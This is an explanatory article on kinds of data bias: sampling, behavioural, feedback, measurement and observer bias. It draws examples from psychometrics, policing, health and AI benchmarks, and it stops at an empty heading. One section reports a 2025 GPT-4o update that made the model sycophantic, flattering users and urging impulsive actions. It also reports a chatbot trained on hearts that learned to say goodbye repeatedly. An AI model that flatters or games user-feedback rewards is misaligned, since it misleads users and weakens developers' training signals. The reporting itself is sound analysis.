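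In California, the average squared error was 0.792 with the proportional samples and 0.832 with the coverage samples, about 5% worse. The models predicted the logarithm of income, so these errors are not in dollars. But when the California models were applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage samples did better in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. A more varied sample is therefore safer when the population the model is used on may differ from the one it was trained on.

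The coverage samples also reduced two measures of unfairness between white people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the California data. One measure, the gap between the distributions of predicted incomes for Native Americans and for everybody, fell from 0.24 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, neither measures how large the errors in Native Americans' predicted incomes were, so the results do not establish that the model became more accurate for them.

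Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that sampling for variety helps small groups only if their members look unusual in the recorded features. In an earlier study of image collections, a method that chose varied pictures did not reliably improve the balance between men and women, because pictures of men and women could be very similar in other respects.

### When oversampling helps and what it costs

Oversampling gives a group a larger share of the data than it has in the population. The analyst can collect more cases from the group or reuse existing ones, and the two methods have different effects.

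Including each of the 50 minority records 19 times makes the two groups equal in size. This helps if the model performed poorly on the minority because that group had only 5% of the weight in the average error. With equal weights, the change that cut the minority's error rate from 40% to 20% would lower the average from 25% to 16%, so the program would accept it. But copies add no information, so the standard error for the minority's illness rate is still 6.5 points, although software that treats the copies as 950 different people will report 1.5. A flexible model may also memorise the 50 people instead of learning what they have in common. Some methods create artificial cases between real ones, which helps only if real people with those characteristics would have similar outcomes.

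Analysts sometimes discard cases from the majority instead. Keeping only 50 of the 950 would raise the majority's standard error to 6.5 points, the same as the smaller group's, without making the smaller group's estimate any more precise.

Any change in proportions also distorts overall figures unless the analyst corrects for it. In the sample with 500 people from each group, 30% have the illness, compared with 12% of the population. Oversampling is itself a selection bias by Suresh and Guttag's wide definition, but unlike in ordinary selection bias, the analyst knows the chances of selection and can weight the results accordingly. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman made this idea central to sampling theory by applying the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample.

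The same problem arises with rare outcomes. If 10% of a lender's borrowers default and the lender oversamples the defaulters until they make up half of the data, the model will predict a 50% risk of default for an average borrower. The lender can correct this by dividing the predicted odds of default by nine.

Collecting new cases adds real information if the features and labels are sound, but it costs money and may harm the people in the data. Chasalow and Levy warn that the search for representative data can lead to exploitation and surveillance, especially of people least able to refuse. More photographs of Black women might reduce false matches in police searches, but they would also make the police better at tracking Black women. People who object to face recognition altogether may reasonably prefer to stay out of the data.

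### Other uses of the term

Mehrabi and colleagues list representation bias and sampling bias separately but call them similar. They attribute sampling bias to "non-random sampling of subgroups", which can make trends in one population fail to generalise to another. In the NIST glossary, Schwartz and colleagues define representation bias in almost the same way. Their definition doesn't cover a group that is small even in a perfectly random sample, which is the case that separates representation bias from selection bias. The glossary partly covers this case under "uncertainty bias", in which algorithms favor groups with more training data because predictions about them are less uncertain. An auditor who relied on the NIST definition could confirm that a hospital had sampled its patients at random, report no representation bias, and overlook a model that performs poorly for pregnant patients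 because the sample has few of them.

Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, use "representational bias" in yet another sense, which need not involve a shortage of data. Their definition is based on leaving out or misrepresenting groups, but their rules for labelling code require a favourable outcome that includes one group and excludes others. A function that puts only men on a list of future team leaders would seem to qualify, but one that puts only women on a list of people to dismiss would not, because they place unfavourable treatment under other headings.

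In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of Britain's data regulator gave the problem in the police results another label, "historical bias in the algorithm". Suresh and Guttag use "historical bias" for bias that comes from accurate data about an unjust world, whereas a false match is an error. The regulator may have meant only that the bias had existed for some time.

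Representational harm is a kind of damage, such as stereotyping, whereas representation bias is one possible cause of damage. The heart attack model with too few female patients has representation bias, but its harm is allocative, since the women it misses do not get treatment. The image search for "CEO" can do representational harm even if millions of pictures of women are available.

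## Behavioural bias: how people act when they produce data

Behavioural bias is distortion that comes from how people act when they produce data. In *Social Data*, Olteanu and colleagues define it as "systematic distortions in user behavior across platforms or contexts", or between the users in different datasets. A dataset can include enough of the right people and still mislead if they act differently where the data is collected than in the setting the analyst wants to study.

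People use the app Foursquare to "check in", or announce where they are. About 75% of check-ins in one study did not match users' real movements, partly because the app had turned checking in into a competition. People also check in more readily at a restaurant than at a doctor's surgery. The records are accurate about what users did in the app, so they suit a study of Foursquare, but they would mislead a city planner who used them to map where people go. The planner's error is also a measurement bias, a term that describes the gap between what was recorded (check-ins) and what the planner wants to measure (visits), while "behavioural bias" describes the cause of that gap.

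Behavioural economists also use "behavioural bias" to mean cognitive bias, which Schwartz and colleagues define as systematic deviation from rational judgement and decision-making. One example is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. These economists compare behaviour with what would be rational, whereas researchers studying social data compare it with how people behave in the setting of interest. Someone who posts only their best holiday photographs may be acting rationally, but the photographs give a false impression of the holiday. Conversely, if a high "original price" on the label leads shoppers to overpay by 10% both online and in shops, they have a cognitive bias, but their online purchases are still a good guide to what they spend in shops.

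It is often hard to tell whether two platforms differ because of who uses them or because of how people act on them. *Evaluation of Biases in Self-reported Demographic and Psychometric Information* (2019) compared surveys on Facebook with traditional ones to separate these causes. Self-selection had a negligible effect, but people rated themselves higher on loyalty and authority in the Facebook survey, probably because of the platform's social character. Answers about the "Big Five" personality traits showed no significant difference. Behavioural bias can therefore affect some questions and not others on the same platform.

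### Unequal activity

Suppose 100 people use a meal-delivery service. Ten of them write 30 reviews each, and the other 90 write one each. Eight of the ten dislike the service, as do 18 of the 90. Everyone gives their overall opinion in every review they write.

| | Frequent reviewers | Occasional reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Reviews | 300 | 90 | 390 |
| People who dislike the service | 8 | 18 | 26 (26%) |
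| Negative reviews | 240 | 18 | 258 (66%) |

Only 26% of people dislike the service, but 66% of reviews are negative. If a is the number of reviews a person writes, and y is 1 for people who dislike the service and 0 for everyone else, then

share of reviews − share of people = covariance of a and y / average of a = 1.566/3.9 = 0.40

This is Meng's identity with each person's number of reviews in place of the 0 or 1 that marked whether they were in the data. The gap is zero if activity is unrelated to opinion.

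An analyst who knows which account wrote each review can correct the figure by counting each person once, but this still leaves out customers who never write reviews. If the service has another 900 such customers and 5% of them dislike it, the true figure for all customers is (26 + 45)/1,000, or 7.1%. No weighting of the reviews can recover this figure, because those 900 customers wrote none.

Organisations can distort counts in the same way. *Social Data* cites a study in which organisations' accounts produced over 60% of the content, so a researcher who treated each post as one citizen's opinion would mostly have measured the views of organisations.

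Schwartz and colleagues call this problem activity bias and define it as a type of selection bias in which a platform takes its training data from its most active users, but their diagram lists it under "use and interpretation" instead of "selection and sampling". The definition is right if the analyst wants to know about people and activity is related to their opinions, as in the example, but not if the analyst wants to know about something else, such as orders. If customers review every order, 66% is the correct share of orders that go to unhappy customers, which the company may need to forecast its revenue.

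Other behavioural biases are not selection biases. Loyalty scores in the Facebook survey were higher because of how people answered, and would have stayed higher even if everyone had taken part equally.

### Differences in content and changes over time

*Social Data* uses the term content production bias for differences in the vocabulary, grammar, meaning or structure of users' texts. For example, one study found that African Americans were more likely to use the Twitter hashtag #BlackLivesMatter. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of protest supporters, and each supporter writes one post about the protest. If 60% of supporters in the first group and 20% in the second use the protest's hashtag, a researcher who collects posts by hashtag will conclude that 75% of the support comes from the first group. Differences in language can also cause errors in software that filters posts or identifies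 their language.

Temporal bias arises when users or their behaviour change over time. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of Twitter users who add a hashtag to draw attention to an event, then drop it while they continue to discuss the event. A count of the hashtag would suggest that they had lost interest. A change in a platform's design can also change behaviour. When Facebook shrank its reply box, users sent shorter replies, more quickly and more often.

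An average can also move in the opposite direction from the behaviour of the people it covers. On Reddit, the average comment got shorter over the years, although comments got longer among users who had joined in the same year. Suppose 100 users write comments of 200 characters one year and 220 the next, and 300 newcomers join in the second year and write comments of 100 characters. If everyone writes equally often, the average falls from 200 to 130, even though every existing user writes longer comments. Mehrabi and colleagues list this error separately, as the longitudinal data fallacy.

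Users also delete posts, so a researcher who collects tweets later sees only the ones users chose to leave up. In a study of tweets from one week in 2013, users later deleted 2.4% of the tweets, and about half of the users deleted at least one.

### The emoji study

Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate behavioural bias with a study of emoji. Each emoji is a standard character, but every company draws its own version. In *“Blissfully happy” or “ready to fight”*, Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016) showed Americans a random selection of drawings by Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. Participants described what each drawing meant and rated the feeling it expressed from −5 to 5. The analysis covered 304 people and 22 emoji.

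The largest differences were for the "grinning face with smiling eyes" emoji. Participants saw Google's version as "blissfully happy" and Apple's as "ready to fight". Ratings of Apple's version differed from those of each of the other four by more than 4.7 points on average, while any two of the others differed by less than 2.

The difference seems to come from presentation, since Miller and colleagues assigned the drawings at random and the people who rated Apple's version should therefore have resembled those who rated Google's. *Social Data* accordingly puts the study under functional biases, which come from a platform's features, and uses it to show that "content presentation influences user behavior". Mehrabi and colleagues could still defend calling it behavioural bias, because the definition requires only that behaviour differ between platforms, whatever the reason. But the study measured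 interpretation more than behaviour. It observed no conversations, although some participants recalled misunderstandings.

Differences between platforms also explain only a small part of the disagreement. Two people's ratings of the same drawing of an emoji differed by 1.86 points on average, compared with 2.03 points when they rated different platforms' drawings of it. A quarter of the time, two people who saw the same drawing disagreed about whether it was positive, neutral or negative.

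The choice of label affects the remedy. If the drawings cause the difference, companies can make them more alike, as Miller and colleagues recommend. If iPhone owners instead used the same picture more sarcastically than other people, new drawings would not help, and an analyst would have to interpret each platform's messages separately.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

The way people give feedback affects language models that learn from it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write answers, scores them with one or more reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals come from hired raters, whose expectations can cause observer bias, and others come from ordinary users. Search engines similarly learn from clicks, which also depend on the order of the results.

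On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

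A simple calculation shows how a second signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

- frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank answer wins as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers frankness.

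OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The user test relied partly on thumbs clicks, the same kind of data that had helped train the model, so it was a poor way to discover that those clicks favoured agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of the model changes over time.

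OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to how the model remembered users, so the company's account does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal.

### Who gives feedback

Few users click feedback buttons, and those who do are not typical of all users. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that dissatisfied users click more often. They cite a system whose feedback suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, but the corrected estimate was 83%.

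Different response rates can produce such a gap. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 9.5% of the 1,700 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The system then receives 83 positive clicks and about 162 negative ones, so 34% are positive. The clicks would look the same if only 34% of users were satisfied and everyone were equally likely to click.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested a correction on simulated feedback, where the plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when given rough figures for how often people click each button, but versions without these figures were wrong by 22 to 33 points. An analyst also cannot simply borrow a correction from another platform. *Social Data* reports that social media users talk more about extreme or positive experiences than about common or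 negative ones, which would push an average in the opposite direction.

Researchers at Meta trained a model on a different signal, the heart that users of the company's chatbot can add to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Hearts partly indicate satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. But people often gave them at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

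Han and colleagues built a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, up from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The model had learned to produce farewells, although a heart on a farewell may express pleasure in the whole conversation.

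### What users reward

Even if everyone gave feedback, people might reward the wrong things. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

Later studies suggest flattery stops helping beyond some point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same model: one told to judge claims on their merits, one given no special instructions, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

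Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the version without special instructions, which was already fairly sycophantic. In a separate automated test, the version without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time.

In another automated test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But the participants never saw this test and were discussing opinions and emails, so their ratings show that they disliked the objective version's manner or its disagreement, not that they disliked accuracy.

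*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Participants rated answers that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Warmth ratings generally peaked at the middle level, which combined support with balanced analysis, and in most conditions fell once answers became sycophantic. Together, these results suggest that training on users' ratings would push a blunt model towards agreement, but they give less reason to expect extreme flattery.

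Feedback can be more useful when it helps a model correct a particular fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared answers that a model revised with and without users' feedback. The revisions with feedback fixed the faults significantly more often. But when a fix depended on the feedback, other language models acting as judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. A developer who relied on those judges could wrongly conclude that the feedback was worthless.

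## Measurement bias in tests and in training labels

Measurement bias is a systematic difference between a recorded value and the construct it stands for, and the size of the difference often varies between groups. It enters the pipeline at r and t, the functions that turn features and outcomes into recorded quantities. A dataset can therefore have measurement bias even if it covers the right people and they behave as they normally do. Psychometricians have worked on the problem since at least the 1960s, because a test score is only a proxy for a pupil's mathematical ability, which nobody can observe directly.

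### Faults in the construct, the method or a single question

Van de Vijver, in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, sorts biases in comparisons between cultures by where they arise. Construct bias means that the construct being measured differs between groups. A questionnaire about being a good son or daughter might ask only about love and respect, and miss much of what the phrase means in a country where children also house their elderly parents. Method bias affects a whole test, for instance when some pupils have never used the kind of computer they have to take it on. Item bias affects a single question, such as an arithmetic problem about baseball that is harder for pupils who don't know the rules.

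The type of bias determines which comparisons remain valid. Suppose unfamiliar computers lower every pupil's score in one school by five marks. A ten-mark gap between two of its pupils means the same as a ten-mark gap elsewhere, but any comparison with another school is wrong by five marks. *Bias and Equivalence* describes such scores as having the same unit but different origins. An examiner who knew the size of the effect could add the five marks back. Such an adjustment cannot correct construct bias, because the scores measure different things.

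### Differential item functioning

To find biased questions, psychometricians look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. A question is free of DIF if, at every level of ability,

P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

Since ability can't be observed directly, analysts usually match people on their total test score. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts people into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Suppose that in the middle band, 60 of 100 people from group A answer the baseball question correctly, compared with 40 of 100 from group B. The odds of a correct answer are 60/40 in group A and 40/60 in group B, so the odds ratio is (60/40)/(40/60) = 2.25. A question without DIF would have a ratio of about 1.

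| Score band | Group A correct | Group B correct | Odds in A | Odds in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| High | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |

The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points in the middle band and only 10 in the high band, where most people get the question right, but the odds ratio is the same. To combine the bands, let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers in group A, c and d the same for group B, and n the number of people in the band. Then

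combined ratio = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n) = (18 + 9)/(8 + 4) = 2.25

A gap in average scores does not by itself show item bias. Suppose that, in both groups, 40% of people with low total scores and 80% of people with high total scores answer a question correctly. If three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B have high totals, 70% of group A and 50% of group B will get the question right. The odds ratio between the groups is 1 within each score band. The 20-point gap comes from the groups' different totals, and explaining those requires evidence from outside the test, for example about schooling.

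Matching on the total score also has a weakness, because the total comes from the same questions. If a poor translation makes every question harder for group B by the same amount, people in group B with a total of 60 will be more able than people in group A with the same total. These matched people will do about equally well on each question, so no question will stand out. DIF analysis can find a question that differs from the rest of the test, but it cannot show that the test as a whole is fair.

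A question can also show DIF without being unfair. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American pupils in grades 3 to 11. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups were compared. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics the test was designed to cover. For example, if two groups have equal total scores on a mathematics test but one is better at geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF, and deleting them would remove a topic the test is meant to cover.

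### Predictive bias

Colleges use tests to predict how applicants will do, and a test can be judged by how accurate those predictions are. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased against or in favour of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for that group. The analyst fits one regression line to all students together, which is the straight line that best predicts college grades from test scores. If the line predicts an average grade of 2.9 for students who scored 600, but those from one group average 2.7, it overpredicts their grades by an average of 0.2.

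Cleary compared Black and white students at three American colleges. At two of them, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, the SAT admissions test overpredicted Black students' grades, so by this definition it was slightly biased in their favour.

The definition treats the grades as correct. The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" of success. If lecturers mark one group too harshly, a fair admissions test will overpredict that group's grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less than the grades are.

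### Why equal measurement and equal prediction conflict

The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that when groups differ in ability, a test that measures ability in the same way for everyone generally cannot also predict grades equally well for everyone.

Suppose an admissions test and college marks both measure one ability on the same scale, with random errors, and both work identically in two groups. Group H has an average ability of 60 and group L an average of 50, with the same spread. The test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in ability, is 0.8 within each group. The best estimate of a student's ability is then

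expected ability = group average + 0.8 × (score − group average)

For a student who scores 60, this gives 60 in group H and 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58 in group L. A score of 60 is unusually high for group L, so students in that group who achieve it are more likely to have been lucky on the day. Their college marks will average 58, compared with 60 for students in group H with the same score. A single regression line will therefore overpredict for group L on average, and the test will count as biased in that group's favour under Cleary's definition, even though it measures everyone in the same way.

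Data from the same students can support the opposite conclusion. If college marks are also 80% reliable, then among students with a college mark of 60, those in group H averaged 60 on the admissions test and those in group L averaged 58. Someone comparing students with equal college marks could therefore argue that the test penalises group L.

In this example, the conflict is (1 − reliability) × (difference in average ability), or 0.2 × 10 = 2 marks. It disappears if the test has no random error or the groups have the same average. Millsap's results assume that a single underlying ability accounts for both the test and the grades, and that all the relationships are linear. Olivera Aguilar explains in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (2010) that, under equal measurement, the two groups' regression lines can have equal slopes only if ability varies equally in both groups. With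 equal slopes, the group with the higher average ability must then have the higher line. Millsap used this as a check in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998). If the group with lower averages on both the test and the grades has the higher line, the difference cannot be a by-product of random error, and the test or the grades must measure the groups differently.

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved a similar result about accepting and rejecting people. They assumed that ability follows a bell curve in each group, that scores rise in a straight line with ability, that errors follow a bell curve of constant width, and that one cut-off applies to everyone. If the test measures ability the same way in both groups and the groups differ only in average ability, it will wrongly reject a larger share of suitable people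 in the lower-scoring group and wrongly accept a larger share of unsuitable people in the higher-scoring group.

Their numerical example shows why. Everyone in it is suitable, but in both groups, people only just above the standard have a 16% chance of failing through bad luck, while people well above it have a 2% chance. In the lower-scoring group, 80% of people are just above the standard, so about 13% fail (0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%). In the higher-scoring group, only 20% are just above it, so about 5% fail.

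In simulations of groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart, the share of suitable people accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted people who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected an error in the original treatment of groups whose abilities vary by different amounts. They also showed that the conflict holds for many distributions besides the bell curve, and for any test that abler people are more likely to pass.

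A college could make the error rates more equal by using a different cut-off for each group, but applicants with the same score would then get different decisions. From 1981, the United States Employment Service similarly ranked job applicants within their own ethnic group, a practice that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to make tests more reliable near the cut-off, where most wrong decisions occur.

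They also argue that equal measurement is the better definition of an unbiased test. Under Cleary's definition, a test developer could sometimes make a test "unbiased" by adding questions that are unfairly hard for the lower-scoring group, because lowering the group's scores would remove the overprediction. The case for Cleary's definition is mainly practical, since it needs only scores and grades, whereas equal measurement requires a model of an ability that nobody can observe.

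Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, examined both properties in data from 176 American colleges. Earlier studies had usually found that admissions tests overpredict the grades of ethnic minorities and underpredict those of women. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences between the groups' regression lines were no longer significant once they allowed for random error in the test, which is consistent with Millsap's argument. But the SAT mathematics section failed the check for equal measurement in 74.5% of the student intakes where they compared Black and white students. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on it than white students with the same estimated ability.

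So a test that predicts too-high grades for Black students, and therefore appears biased in their favour by Cleary's definition, may also understate their mathematical ability. The estimate depends on at least one of the other measures, which included high-school grades and the writing section, working the same way for both groups.

### From test questions to training labels

Machine-learning researchers rediscovered much of this work. Hutchinson and Mitchell compared test questions to a model's features and test scores to its output. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a fair selection procedure should accept the same share of the suitable people in every group. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same rule in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". But Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart in machine learning to differential item functioning (DIF). They suggested one for lenders,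 who could compare the incomes of applicants from different groups who have the same predicted chance of repaying.

Such a check applies to the features, and a faulty label is harder to detect. An analyst can compare a suspect test question with the other questions, but a model often has only one label, which developers use both to train the model and to evaluate it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied reliability and validity, two ideas from psychometrics, to computer systems. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and valid if it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven parts, several of which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises. A measure has content validity if it covers every relevant aspect of the construct, convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same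 construct, and predictive validity if it predicts related outcomes. A label can have one kind of validity and lack another, as when arrests predict later arrests well but may leave out most crime.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 10% of whom commit an offence during the year. Police detect 20% of the offenders in the north and 40% in the south, because they patrol the south more heavily.

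| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who offend | 100 | 100 |
| Share of offenders detected | 20% | 40% |
| Residents with an arrest | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Offenders among residents without an arrest | 80 of 980 (8.2%) | 60 of 960 (6.25%) |

Everyone arrested in this example did commit an offence, yet the records make southerners look twice as likely to offend. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate southerners as twice as risky, and a test against later arrests would confirm its accuracy. If the police also used the records to decide where to patrol, they could widen the difference in how often offences are detected.

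If the police had instead detected 30% of offenders in both districts, each would have an arrest rate of 3%. Those rates would far understate the true rate of 10%, but a comparison between the districts would be correct. An analyst cannot tell from the records alone whether detection differs, because arrest rates of 2% and 4% would also result if southerners offended twice as often and the police detected the same share of offenders in both districts. The analyst needs another measure, such as a survey of crime victims.

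The same problem affects the dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, because researchers on both sides counted someone as a reoffender only if the justice system had recorded a new offence. One side pointed out that the program's scores were equally accurate across racial groups, and the other that it more often wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend. Heesen and Romeijn note that a program generally cannot satisfy both sides' standards when groups reoffend at different rates.

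If detection differs between groups, the figures for both may be wrong. Suppose a program labels some people in a northern and a southern district as high-risk, and police later arrest 16% of those labelled in each, so the label looks equally reliable in both. But if police catch 20% of reoffenders in the north and 40% in the south, then 80% of the labelled northerners reoffended, compared with 40% of the labelled southerners. In some places or for some offences, the real rate could instead be higher in the south. Police are more likely to learn of a murder than of a drug sale, so an arrest for murder is probably a better proxy for the crime than an arrest for drug dealing.

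### Health cost as a measure of health need

The best-known study of a faulty label is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The program's label was the cost of a patient's care. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

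Suppose, for example, that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. A white patient qualifies with three chronic illnesses, but a Black patient needs four, even though the model predicts both patients' costs exactly. If the developer instead trained the model to predict the number of illnesses and set the threshold at three, both patients would qualify with three.

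Obermeyer and colleagues tested other labels in a similar way and found that a model trained on patients' chronic conditions would select a larger share of Black patients. The developer could therefore correct much of the problem without collecting data on new people.

Under Cleary's definition, whether such a program is biased depends on the outcome chosen. The program has no predictive bias for cost, because it does not consistently overpredict or underpredict cost for either group, but it underpredicts illness for Black patients. An insurer that only wanted to set next year's budget could use the cost predictions as they are. Measurement bias arises when a health system uses the same predictions to measure who needs help. The unequal spending behind the predictions may be unjust in either case.

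### Biased questions in AI benchmarks

Researchers now apply these methods to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to test AI models, with the models in place of pupils. The analysis requires a record of each model's answer to each question, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for benchmark results to include these records.

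Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for questions that become unusually hard or easy in translation. They tested about 100 language models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, in seven. For each language, they estimated every question's difficulty from

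P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Some languages are harder for the models overall, so Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as a fixed reference. They then measured how far the difficulty of each remaining question had shifted relative to English. On average across languages, 48.3% of the MGSM questions they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. The average shift on MGSM, ignoring direction, was 1.14 units of difficulty, which changes the odds of a correct answer by a factor of e^1.14, or about 3.1, compared with an odds ratio of 2.25 for the baseball question.

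A bad translation is one possible cause. Another is that the training data covered certain topics more often in English than in Swahili. The method has the same weakness as matching on total scores, because a fault that also affected the reference questions would distort every other estimate. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the largest models may show a different pattern.

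Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to results for 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Closed models, which users can reach only through their developers' services, averaged 0.776, compared with 0.507 for models that anyone can download. Yet no request showed differential item functioning (DIF) between the two groups once the analysis matched models on their overall tendency to refuse, so the large gap in averages occurred without detectable item bias.

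However, 13 requests showed differential item functioning (DIF) between OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately within each type, only one request still showed DIF. The earlier result most likely arose because a single score combines different abilities. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the words, so two models with the same total can differ in how readily they refuse dangerous requests. But separate matching can hide real differences between the companies' models, and with 11 models spread over three score bands, the analysis could easily miss a moderate bias.

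A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a language model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) reports that a personality test failed the check for equal measurement between people and language models. A model that scores higher than most people on a trait such as agreeableness may therefore not have more of that trait, because its answers need not be related to one another as people's are.

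## Observer bias: the expectations of whoever records

Observer bias is systematic error introduced by whoever makes a record. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, say it arises when predispositions such as hope or expectation pull an assessment away from the truth. Medical researchers also call it detection bias or ascertainment bias, and they class it as a form of information bias. For example, a surgeon who believes in a new dressing may record an almost closed wound as healed. The record then differs from the construct it is meant to measure, so observer bias is also a measurement bias, named for its cause.

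People may also change their behaviour because someone is watching, which is a different problem from the observer's expectations. If nurses wash their hands more often while an inspector is on the ward, the inspector's count is accurate for that visit but higher than it would be at other times.

An experimenter can also influence the subjects. In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 students 60 rats to run through a maze. They told some students that their rats came from a strain that was good at mazes, and others that theirs came from a bad one. They had divided the rats at random, but the students recorded better results for the supposedly better rats. The students may have influenced those rats by handling them more gently, so that they really did run faster and the records were accurate. Or the students may have stopped the watch a little sooner for them, which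 would make the records wrong. Only the second is observer bias in the strict sense. Having someone time the runs from a film, without knowing which rats were which, would have corrected the timing errors but not the effect of the handling.

In their preprint, Mehrabi and colleagues define observer bias more loosely, as what happens when researchers "subconsciously project their expectations onto the research". Researchers may do this by influencing participants, for instance in an interview, or by cherry-picking participants or statistics that favour their research. The second is a form of selection, and neither is an error in recording. Someone who checked a set of X-ray labels against this definition could therefore miss the main danger, that the radiologists knew the suspected diagnosis before they looked.

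### Blinded and unblinded assessors

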